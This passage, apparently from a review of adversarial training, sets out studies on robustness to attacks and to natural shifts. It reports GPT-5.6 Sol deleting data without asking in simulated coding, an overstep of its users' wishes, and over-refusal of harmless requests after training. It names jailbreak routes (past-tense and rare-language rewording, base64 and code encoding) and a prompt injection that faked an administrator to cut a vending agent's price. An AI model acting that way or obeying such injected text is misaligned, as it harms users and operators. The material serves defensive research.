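The first three test sets came from people trying to fool a model, and training on questions written that way improved results on those sets. On the other four, training on ordinary questions worked better. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT itself, ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of 12 outside test sets.

The study also tested adding attack data to existing training data, as practitioners normally would. RoBERTa scored 47.5% on TriviaQA when trained on only the original 23,100 questions. Adding successful attempts lowered this to 38.8%, while adding a sample of all the same writers' attempts, successful or not, lowered it only to 46.7%. Adding ordinary questions raised it to 48.0%.

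Part of the reason is that a bonus for fooling the model changes what people ask. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that fooled BERT. The writers had probably learnt that BERT was good at dates and asked about them less. The adversarial questions required numerical reasoning more often, which fits the gain on DROP.

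Wrong answers in the training data may be another reason. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded a writer's work if at least 20% of the checked questions were faulty. Some faulty questions must have remained, and they would be concentrated among the questions counted as fooling the model, as mislabelled inputs are among the successes of an automatic search. Kaushik and colleagues don't measure how much this contributed.

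### Keeping only the hard examples

Another way to train on failures is to throw away the examples that models find easy. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, compared this with adding data on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, and recognising digits. Their filter removed 90% of the training data and kept the hardest tenth. These are average accuracies on shifted test sets:

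| Training data | Sentence pairs | Question answering | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7% | 32.9% | 46.0% |
| Original plus other datasets | 63.3% | 42.7% | 47.4% |
| Original plus altered copies | 63.1% | 32.4% | 53.2% |
| Hardest tenth only | 65.8% | 21.4% | 33.7% |

Only the digits experiment used an attack to make its altered copies, the autoencoder-based one from Qiao and colleagues. Adding these images to training improved accuracy on all three shifted collections and made the classifier more robust to attacks, so the two goals don't always conflict. Even so, a method that passed the images through random filters and trained the classifier to answer consistently reached 68.7%.

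Filtering helped on sentence pairs, but the gain came entirely from HANS, a test designed to defeat shortcuts such as counting the words two sentences share. Accuracy on two parts of HANS rose from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%. Accuracy on the other seven tests in the average did not improve overall, and accuracy on familiar sentence pairs fell from 89.6% to 62.6%. Easy examples are often the ones a shortcut solves, so discarding them can remove a spurious feature from the training data, but it also discards most of what the model needed to learn.

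On all three tasks, filtering made the models less robust to attacks. For digits, Gokhale and colleagues found that accuracy on shifted data and robustness to attacks both rose as the training set grew. A larger training set could improve both, so this doesn't mean that one causes the other.

### Vision-language models in 2026

Recent work studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned its image component on attacked images to produce robust CLIP. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compares robust CLIP with the original on natural variation in three tasks: classifying images, outlining the objects in them, and answering questions about them. Robust CLIP did worse in most cases. CLIP was trained on far more varied images than an ImageNet classifier is, so it may have more natural robustness to lose.

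The fine-tuning objective also matters. Most methods teach CLIP to classify a fixed set of attacked images. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) instead keeps CLIP's original training objective, which rewards matching each image with its own text, and reports better robustness across new datasets and shifts. Its main aim is to resist attacks on datasets not used in fine-tuning, so this result doesn't settle whether a developer worried only about natural shifts should train on attacked images at all.

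The same reservation applies to *AGFT* (2026), which describes another way to fine-tune CLIP on attacked ImageNet images. Its method scored lower than a rival adversarial method on ImageNet but higher on ImageNet-R and another shifted version of ImageNet. This comparison helps in choosing between the two adversarial methods, but the robust CLIP result is more relevant to deciding whether to use adversarial fine-tuning at all.

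### Why training on attacks can increase reliance on spurious features

Lower ordinary accuracy explains some of the harm, but not all of it. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training gives a model a reason to use spurious features. They start with a linear model, which predicts a number $y$ by multiplying each feature in $x$ by a weight in $w$ and adding the results. If an attacker can add a change $\delta$ of size up to $\epsilon$, the worst squared error is

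$$\max_{\delta}\big(y-w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-w\cdot x|+\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_*\big)^2.$$

The last term measures the size of the weights, and how it measures size depends on how the threat model limits the change. Training against the attack therefore favours small weights, and a model can sometimes shrink its weights by spreading them over more features.

Suppose that a core feature, which determines the right answer, and a spurious feature always have equal values in the training data. Weights of $(1,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ then make identical predictions. The attacker's effect on the prediction, as a multiple of $\epsilon$, is different:

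| Limit on the attacker | How to measure the weights | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change over all features ($\ell_1$) | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| Straight-line distance ($\ell_2$) | Square root of the sum of squares | 1 | 0.71 |
| Change to each feature ($\ell_\infty$) | Sum of the weights | 1 | 1 |

Under the first two limits, the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between the two features, so using the spurious feature makes the model harder to fool. Under the third, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so spreading the weights across both features doesn't help. But if the spurious feature always has twice the value of the core one, weights of $(0,0.5)$ also make the same predictions and halve the attacker's effect under the third limit. Real spurious features don't track core ones exactly, so training has to balance smaller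 weights against less accurate predictions.

The shop's old web form asked for an order number only for refunds, which could cause the same problem. An attacker allowed to change only a few characters can disguise the word "refund" or damage the order number, but may not be able to do both. An assistant that looks for both is therefore harder to fool, but it is also more likely to fail when the shop drops the order number from the form.

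Moayeri and colleagues tested whether adversarial training helps with natural shifts, using 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. These covered two sizes of ResNet, five attack strengths, and two ways of limiting the attack, either by the straight-line distance between the original and altered images or by the change to each pixel. One test pasted objects onto new backgrounds and measured how much accuracy fell when the backgrounds were random instead of from the object's own category. Accuracy fell more than it did for ordinary classifiers in nine of the ten classifiers trained with the distance limit and five of the ten trained with the per-pixel limit. One ResNet-50 trained against a strong attack lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

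A second test used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which 95% of the training images show water birds over water or land birds over land. The researchers kept each network fixed and trained only a new final layer. All ten networks trained with the distance limit, and six of the ten trained with the pixel limit, had a wider accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than ordinary networks did.

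The theory also predicts that adversarial training should do no extra harm when a shift leaves the spurious features intact. On images with artificial noise and blur, the adversarially trained classifiers kept about the same proportion of their ImageNet accuracy as ordinary ones. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs people took of household objects in their homes, they kept a smaller proportion than ordinary ones did. This fits the theory, but ObjectNet also changes the objects' rotation and the camera's viewpoint, so backgrounds may not account for the whole difference.

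The same model can rely less on texture and more on backgrounds. That may be why adversarial training helps with some pictures in ImageNet-R, where the texture has changed, but hurts on ObjectNet.

### When attacks reduce reliance on spurious features

Training on attack-generated inputs can also have the opposite effect. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) finds that the direction of the effect depends on how reliably the spurious feature matches the label in the training data and how easy each feature is to read.

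They measure the second with separability, $m$. It is the square of the distance, in standard deviations, from the dividing line between two classes to the centre of either class. Let the core feature have separability $m_1=1$ and the spurious feature $m_2=4$. A classifier that used only the core feature would be right 84.1% of the time. The spurious feature is easier to read, but it sometimes points to the wrong answer. If $\tau$ is the weight on the spurious feature relative to the core one, accuracy is

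$$\frac12\left[1+\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{m_1\pm\tau m_2}{\sqrt{2(m_1+\tau^2m_2)}}\right)\right],$$

with a plus sign where the spurious cue holds and a minus sign where it fails. The error function, erf, rises from −1 to 1.

At $\tau=1$, the fraction is $5/\sqrt{10}\approx1.58$ where the cue holds, giving an accuracy of 98.7%. Where the cue fails, it is $-3/\sqrt{10}\approx-0.95$, giving 9.0%. At $\tau=0.2$, the fraction is $1.8/\sqrt{2.32}\approx1.18$ where the cue holds, giving 95.3%, and $0.2/\sqrt{2.32}\approx0.13$ where it fails, giving 57.4%. The last two columns below combine these results for two mixtures of examples.

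| Spurious weight | Cue holds | Cue fails | Cue holds in 95% of examples | Cue holds in half of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 9.0% | 94.2% | 53.9% |
| 0.2 | 95.3% | 57.4% | 93.4% | 76.3% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

If the cue holds in 95% of the training data, changing its weight from 1 to 0.2 changes training accuracy by less than a point. After a shift that makes the cue useless, the same change in weight changes accuracy by more than 22 points. Ordinary training therefore does little to favor the safer weight, and a modest push from an attack could matter a great deal.

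Wang and colleagues find the direction of that push by simplifying adversarial training to two stages. They fit a classifier to ordinary data, use it to move every training example a small step towards the wrong answer, and fit a second classifier to the moved examples. A rough calculation shows why the result varies. Suppose the attack moves each feature by 0.2 standard deviations. If a spurious feature has class centres 2 standard deviations from the line and agrees with the right answer 95% of the time, its average distance towards the right answer is $0.95\times2-0.05\times2=1.8$ standard deviations before the attack and 1.6 after it.

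| Training data | Core feature, before and after | Spurious feature, before and after | Spurious divided by core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature easier to read, cue holds in 95% | 1.0 → 0.8 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 1.80 → 2.00 |
| Spurious feature easier to read, cue holds in 60% | 1.0 → 0.8 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.40 → 0.25 |
| Core feature easier to read, cue holds in 95% | 2.0 → 1.8 | 0.9 → 0.7 | 0.45 → 0.39 |

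The attack reduces both features by the same amount, so the weaker one loses a larger share. In a classifier fitted by least squares, the spurious weight changes in proportion to the last column. It rises by 11% in the first case and falls by 38% in the second and 14% in the third.

Wang and colleagues, who choose the classifier with the highest accuracy, find the same pattern. Attacks with a limit on each feature made the second classifier worse on balanced data when the spurious feature was easier to read than the core feature and nearly always matched the label. The same attacks improved the classifier when the spurious feature matched the label only moderately often, or when the core feature was easier to read.

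Training on attacks limited by Euclidean (L2) distance brought no consistent improvement. These attacks change each feature in proportion to the classifier's weight on it. A well-fitted classifier already gives less weight to a cue that sometimes fails, so they weaken that cue less than the core feature. This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues' finding that reliance on backgrounds increased more under the same limit.

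These conditions come from simulated data with two features and a linear classifier. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with attacks at every training step. They note, though, that separability is hard to measure in real data. The shop couldn't easily calculate whether an order number is easier for its assistant to read than a request for money. But it could collect refund requests without order numbers and delivery queries with them, and compare the assistant's accuracy on these messages before and after it trains on attacks.

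## Can one training method protect a language model against both attacks and ordinary rewording?

A language model may refuse a request in one wording and comply with it in another. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got past models' refusals by putting harmful requests in the past tense, and Yong and colleagues by translating them into languages that are rare in training data. A model that withstands an optimised attack may still comply with a harmful request reworded in either way, and people write in the past tense and in other languages every day with no intent to attack.

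Suppose the shop's assistant must not give out other customers' addresses. It refuses "Give me Mrs Hill's address" but answers "Which address did Mrs Hill use last spring?" The shop wants it to refuse both, but to answer Mrs Hill when she has logged in and asks "Which address did I use last spring?" Refusing her would be over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

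Several training methods make models much harder to attack, and some of the protection extends to prompts unlike those used in training. There is much less evidence on whether these methods also protect against ordinary rewording. Where researchers have published figures for over-refusal, the strongest defences usually increase it.

### Poor coverage and weak search

Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training can fail because of poor coverage or a weak local search. If every training example is a direct command, the assistant never learns to refuse the same request reworded as a question about last spring, however thoroughly the attack searches around each command. If the local search is weak, the assistant remains vulnerable to odd strings of characters added to commands it has already seen. Hu and colleagues think researchers have worked hard on the search and neglected coverage.

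The two weaknesses involve different kinds of input. A model-specific input makes one model fail and seldom transfers to others. A data-specific input is a natural input that makes many models fail because their training examples did not cover it. Models tend to share these gaps because they learn from much of the same text.

### Searching inside the model

Attacking text by trying out actual words is slow, so continuous adversarial training attacks the numbers that represent the words. A language model turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers, each of which produces new lists called activations. The attack adds a change $\delta$ to the embeddings and follows the gradient, much as an attack on pixels does. Training then teaches the model to refuse despite this change. Hu and colleagues report that this is orders of magnitude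 more efficient than earlier training against attacks on words. Latent adversarial training applies the same method deeper in the model, to the activations.

The altered embeddings don't have to match any text a person could type, so the search can find weaknesses that word swaps would miss, but each search still starts from a training prompt. Changing the embeddings alters the values at each position without adding positions, so it can't turn a short command into a longer question. It might affect later layers in a similar way to that rewording, but the method doesn't ensure this.

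### Consistency training

Consistency training deals with altered prompts more directly, by teaching a model to treat an altered prompt as it treats the plain one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions at Google DeepMind. The first, which Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the model's answers:

1. Give the model a plain prompt $x_0$ and record its answer $y$.
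2. Add irrelevant text to the prompt, such as a role-play scenario, to get $x'$.
3. Train the model to give the answer $y$ to $x'$.

The training loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x'),\qquad y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the model's parameters before this training. Nobody has to write the correct answers. If the shop changes its policy on addresses and the assistant follows the new policy when asked plainly, the training data can be regenerated to match.

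The second version penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on the altered prompt and the original model's activations on the plain one. Irpan and colleagues first checked that this could work by copying activations from plain prompts into a small Gemma model while it read altered ones. The altered prompts suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and copying the activations raised how often the model resisted the suggestion from 49% to 86%.

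For jailbreaks, they trained only on cases in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the altered one. This gave between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash over two sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests:

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| On activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
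| On answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| On both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On one of the attack sets, training on answers cut the attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also substantially reduced the share of harmless requests that the model answered. The harmless sets contain only 191 prompts, all resembling harmful ones, so they exaggerate how often an ordinary user would notice this reduction. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless look-alikes to the training data would solve the problem, but they left these out to compare the methods on their own.

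They also tried both methods on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Many people mention the answer they expect in their questions, and the model should not adopt it if it is wrong. The two methods worked about equally well here, and training on answers did not reduce accuracy on the plain questions. Consistency training can therefore help with both attacks and ordinary wording that suggests an answer. However, they trained for the two problems separately, so the results don't show that one model can learn to handle both at once.

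Neither experiment involved rewording the request itself. Training on answers could use any pair of prompts, including a command and a past-tense question. The activation method would be hard to apply to such a pair, because it compares only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. For example, "Give me Mrs Hill's address" and "Which address did Mrs Hill use last spring?" share almost no tokens at the end.

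Consistency training also assumes that the model handles the plain prompt correctly. If the assistant gives out addresses when someone asks plainly, it will learn to do so however the request is worded. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that such training can worsen misalignment a model already has. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also learn to ignore too much. For example, it might treat the fact that Mrs Hill has logged in as irrelevant wrapping, even though that fact changes the right answer.

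### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu and colleagues try to solve both the coverage and search problems with Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which starts from a harmful answer and works backwards to the prompts that might have produced it. An ordinary language model can't easily do this because it writes from left to right. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere, so DAT gives it the answer and has it generate the prompt. In the shop example, DAT would give it "Mrs Hill's address is" and collect many different messages that could have come before it.

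The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a harmful behaviour from an existing benchmark, along with the start of an answer that complies.
2. Have a diffusion model generate 1,000 prompts that fit the answer.
3. Give each prompt to the model that needs protection, and have a judge model score how harmful the reply is.
4. Keep the 16 prompts with the most harmful replies. Over all behaviours, this gives 1,600 prompts.
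5. Run continuous adversarial training on these prompts.

The first four steps improve coverage, and the last performs the local search. Write $y$ for the harmful answer, $r$ for a refusal and $p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)$ for the diffusion model's distribution of prompts given $y$. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big\{\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)\big\}\Big]+\lambda\,L_{\text{KL}}.$$

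The expression in curly brackets is high when the model gives the harmful answer a higher probability than the refusal. Suppose that for one prompt the two logarithms are −30 and −10, so the loss is −20. The search finds a change to the embeddings that moves them to −12 and −22, which raises the loss to 10. Training then adjusts the model to lower the loss again. The last term, $L_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the model's answers to ordinary chat prompts have drifted from those of the original model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

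#### What the bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that a good enough generator can stand in for real prompts. Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ be the average worst-case loss over the natural prompts that lead to harmful answers, and $R_{\text{diff}}$ the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. The proof makes two assumptions. The loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the two distributions of prompts differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, averaged over harmful answers. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of prompts. Then

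$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

For any one harmful answer, the two risks are averages of the same loss over different distributions of prompts. These averages differ by at most $2M$ times the total variation distance between the distributions, and averaging over the answers proves the result.

For example, suppose $M$ is 10 and 5% of natural prompts are in the past tense. The generator never produces these but produces all the others in the right proportions, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the bound is $2\times10\times0.05=1$. If the model's average loss on generated prompts is −8, its average on natural prompts is at most −7. If the model fails completely on past-tense prompts, with a loss of 10, its average on natural prompts is $0.95\times(-8)+0.05\times10=-7.1$, which is still below −7. The guarantee holds even though every past-tense request succeeds, and an attacker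 who knows this will send only past-tense requests.

Hu and colleagues don't measure $\varepsilon$ for their diffusion model, so the theorem doesn't give a figure for any real system. It also applies to unfiltered prompts from the generator, whereas the experiments keep only the 16 most effective of every 1,000. It covers only prompts that lead to harmful answers, so it places no limit on over-refusal.

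#### Results on Llama3-8B

Hu and colleagues tested the method on 100 harmful behaviours from a different benchmark, using five kinds of attack. The first adds a string of tokens found by following the gradient, and the second has a language model rewrite the request. The third scrambles the request's words, letters and capitals at random 1,000 times, and the fourth repeats the plain request 1,000 times. The fifth uses about a thousand prompts from a diffusion model. A behaviour counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. The figures are percentages, and the last column shows compliance with questions from XSTest that look harmful but are not.

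| Training | Gradient | Rewriting | Scrambling | Repetition | Diffusion | Any attack | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous adversarial | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent adversarial | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT (mixed attacks) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
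| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

DAT left 36% of behaviours vulnerable to at least one attack, compared with 77% for MixAT, the best earlier form of adversarial training, which combines attacks on words with attacks on embeddings. Training on diffusion prompts without the local search left 88% vulnerable, almost all of them to random scrambling. Continuous training alone also left 88% vulnerable, but to diffusion prompts. Against these attacks, at least, a model needs both the coverage that diffusion prompts provide and the local search.

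#### How much depends on the generator?

DAT trains on prompts from a diffusion model, and its advantage appears mainly on a test that uses prompts of the same kind. The share of behaviours that at least one of the other four attacks broke must lie between the largest figure in their columns and the sum of the four. That range is 8–18% for DAT, 13–17% for continuous training and 4–10% for MixAT, so DAT's lead over MixAT comes entirely from the diffusion attack. The same is true of Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, where the ranges are 5–8% for DAT and 5–7% for MixAT.

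The result still has some value because the test behaviours come from a different benchmark, so the model must have learned something more general than refusing 100 particular requests. Hu and colleagues also found that diffusion prompts which worked on Llama3-8B transferred to five other models much more often than the gradient or scrambling attacks did, so the diffusion prompts seem to exploit weaknesses that models share.

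Of the attacks tested, the rewriting attack is the closest to ordinary rewording by a different generator. Compared with continuous training alone, DAT reduced the number of behaviours this attack broke from 13 to 8 on Llama3-8B and from 14 to 0 on Qwen2.5-14B. The Llama difference could easily be chance. The Qwen difference probably isn't, but on Qwen the local search for DAT ran for 40 steps instead of 20, so better coverage may not explain all of it. Hu and colleagues did not test requests in the past tense or in translation, although these failures motivated the method.

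Hu and colleagues tested whether the choice of diffusion prompts matters. Training on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour blocked the diffusion attack on 78% of behaviours, while training on the 16 least effective blocked it on 39%. Training on even one highly effective prompt blocked it on 46%. They conclude that training needs data-specific prompts. But they measured effectiveness on the same model they were training, so the selected prompts may just exploit that model's weaknesses. Selecting prompts that broke several other models would distinguish between the two explanations.

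#### The cost in over-refusal

After DAT, Llama3-8B complied with 46.4% of the harmless requests, down from 66.0%. Continuous training alone also lowered compliance to 46.4%, while training on diffusion prompts alone lowered it to 53.6%, so the extra coverage does not seem to be the main cause of the drop. Scores on general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would miss the problem. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance fell from 74.8% to 46.4%.

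If one in 1,000 of the shop's messages resembles a harmful request, a drop of 19.6 points would mean about 20 more wrong refusals per 100,000 messages. That may be acceptable if the assistant has to protect addresses, but it is harder to justify if the assistant only answers questions about kettles. The developer has some control over the trade-off between compliance and resistance to attacks. When Hu and colleagues tuned DAT until compliance was close to the original model's, it resisted diffusion prompts about as well as earlier methods did at their usual settings.

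### Do larger models need less coverage?

A larger model might generalise a rule about commands to questions. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied how model size affects adversarial training, using models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. Most were classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam. In each round, the team attacked 200 examples by appending ten tokens to each, put the results into a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

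Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power overall, because each example takes more computation to process. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved. Llama3-8B, by contrast, became less compliant, but spam classification has no real equivalent of an unnecessary refusal.

Howe and colleagues moved the added tokens to test whether the defence covered a change not seen in training. When the tokens appeared 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model resisted them reliably, whatever its size. These models are small by current standards, but the results are a reason not to assume that training against added tokens protects a model from requests in another tense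 or language.

The study also compared the computing power needed for attack and defence. If both sides doubled their computing power, the attacker gained at every model size. The attacker's advantage was smaller with larger models, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continued.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has tried a much larger version of this contest. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacking model that trained alongside the models it attacked. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Most of it concerned prompt injection, and it worked as follows:

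1. Choose an ordinary task for the defending model, a place where an outsider could insert text, such as an email or web page, and a harmful goal for the attacker.
2. Let the attacker write a message, try it on the defender, read the result and revise it.
3. Reject the final message if it breaks the threat model, for example by changing something an outsider could not control. The attacker then gets no reward.
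4. Insert the message and let the defender continue with its task.
5. Reward the attacker if it achieves its goal, and the defender if it resists and also completes the task.
6. Update both models and repeat.

The reward for completing the task discourages the defender from becoming safe by refusing everything. Using many defenders also mattered because, with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, much like the red-teaming searches that keep finding the same prompt.

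OpenAI's announcement of the work, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of new scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Practice on the target explains part of this gap. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, without special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did considerably better when it could test its attacks on the target first. In another test, GPT-Red persuaded an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. Its message contained fake data that made it seem to come from a trusted administrator, and the shop's assistant might believe such a message too.

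#### Failure rates of later models

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had already used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train several models, but not GPT-5.1. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gives scores on known injection attacks, shown here as failure rates. Connectors are links to services such as email.

| Source of the malicious text | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
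|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 35.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Search results and function calls | 57.7% | 43.2% | 30.3% | 9.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user's own message tries to override higher-priority instructions. Indirect injections, which arrive through tools and documents, succeeded more often, at an average rate of 3.77% according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The article notes that such figures are not the probability of a real breach. An attacker who can try many times will also succeed more often than these figures suggest.

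Some of these attacks resemble the training data, so Wallace and colleagues also trained on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half, and kept some datasets and all coding tasks out of training. On these harder tests, the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50%, reaching 89% in the best case. Wrong labels and ambiguous tasks account for some of the remaining failures. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the attacks that people had written for the new scenarios, the only attack that appeared to succeed had been graded incorrectly. These results are much better evidence of protection against unfamiliar injections than the 0.05% figure.

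### Prompt injection and ordinary users

Resisting prompt injection mostly means ignoring text that has no authority, such as an instruction hidden in a web page, while coping with ordinary rewording means understanding the user's requests, which do have authority, however they are phrased. A model could therefore become very good at resisting injection without getting better at handling rewording. For example, the shop's assistant might ignore every message from a fake administrator and still fail to recognize a refund request written in Scots.

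OpenAI's other results show no sign that the gains spread to ordinary use. After replaying recent ChatGPT conversations, the company predicted about the same rate of disallowed content for GPT-5.6 Sol as for GPT-5.5. The rate for sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and the rate for bad answers about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the versions released in ChatGPT that August, also calls their resistance to jailbreaks comparable to that of recent models.

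In simulated coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took severely unwanted actions, such as deleting data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 did. It resisted outsiders' instructions better than GPT-5.5 but went further beyond what its users wanted.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of GPT-Red, because GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red and much else changed between the two models. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, so more jailbreak training might still help.

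OpenAI says it designed tests for over-refusal and found that GPT-5.6's gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests by default. It published no figures for these tests, so nobody outside the company can compare any loss with the fall of almost 20 points in Llama3-8B. The reward for completing the original task makes a smaller loss plausible, but it may not stop the assistant from wrongly ignoring third-party instructions that the user has asked it to follow. For example, a customer might forward an email from the kettle's manufacturer and ask the assistant to follow the returns instructions in it.

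The shop could test protection and over-refusal together by writing requests in pairs, one asking for another customer's address and one asking for the customer's own. Staff would reword both in the past tense, in Scots and in Polish, and check that each version keeps its meaning. An assistant that refuses both requests has learned to avoid the subject of addresses, and one that answers both has failed to recognize the reworded request for someone else's address.

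## Do input filters and detectors still work when inputs shift?

The shop could also leave the assistant unchanged and check each message before the assistant reads it. A malicious-prompt classifier learns from examples labelled "malicious" or "harmless" and looks for messages that resemble known attacks. An OOD detector can learn from ordinary messages alone and looks for anything unlike them. Either filter scores each message and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The shop can then block the flagged message or send it to staff.

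When inputs change, the two filters tend to make opposite mistakes:

| Message | Likely result from the classifier | Likely result from the detector |
|---|---|---|
| An attack much like those in the training data | Flags it | Flags it if the wording is unusual |
| An attack in a code that the classifier never saw in training | Misses it | Flags it |
| A refund request in Scots | Lets it through, unless Scots resembles its idea of an attack | Flags it wrongly |

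In tests reported in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), the safety classifier LlamaGuard-8B caught 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts. It caught 20% when an attack hid the prompts in program code and 12% when another attack encoded them in base64. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the top classifier on published test prompts caught 91.0% of them but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The new prompts' purpose was also better disguised, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop.

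In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue for using a detector instead. Their detector learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags a new prompt if its meaning is too far from theirs. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the offensive messages in one benchmark, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. However, the safe test prompts came from the same collections as the training data, while the offensive messages came from a different one, so the detector could have done well just by telling the collections apart. Better evidence comes from a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, on which it made 75% fewer false alarms than traditional methods.

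Ganguly and colleagues also write that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition. Attacks that use ordinary rewordings are a counterexample.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even if a filter has a low false-alarm rate, most of the messages it flags can be harmless. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of a million harmless messages, or 10,000, and catches 90 of 100 malicious ones. Only 90 of the 10,090 flagged messages are then malicious, or 0.9%. Reviewing all the flagged messages at one a minute would take 168 hours.

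If $\pi$ is the share of messages that are malicious, $t$ the share of these that the filter catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then the malicious share of the flagged messages is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Catching all 100 malicious messages would raise this share only to 1.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.3%.

Developers usually control a detector's false-alarm rate by scoring a sample of harmless messages and setting the threshold so that, say, 5% of them score above it. This works only if later messages resemble the sample. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this assumption on detectors that examine a language model's internal activity. They set thresholds for 5% false alarms using a curated set of instructions, then measured the false alarms on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. One detector wrongly flagged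 between 11.6% and 27.2% of these prompts, depending on the language model.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts controlled false alarms better, but it also revealed that the detectors missed most attacks of some kinds. The shop can't do this for its phone line until the line opens, so it should expect the false-alarm rate to change then.

### What the area under the ROC curve measures

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. The ROC curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless messages flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it, called AUROC or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless message:

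$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr\big[s(x_{\text{attack}})>s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big],$$

where $s$ is the filter's score and ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

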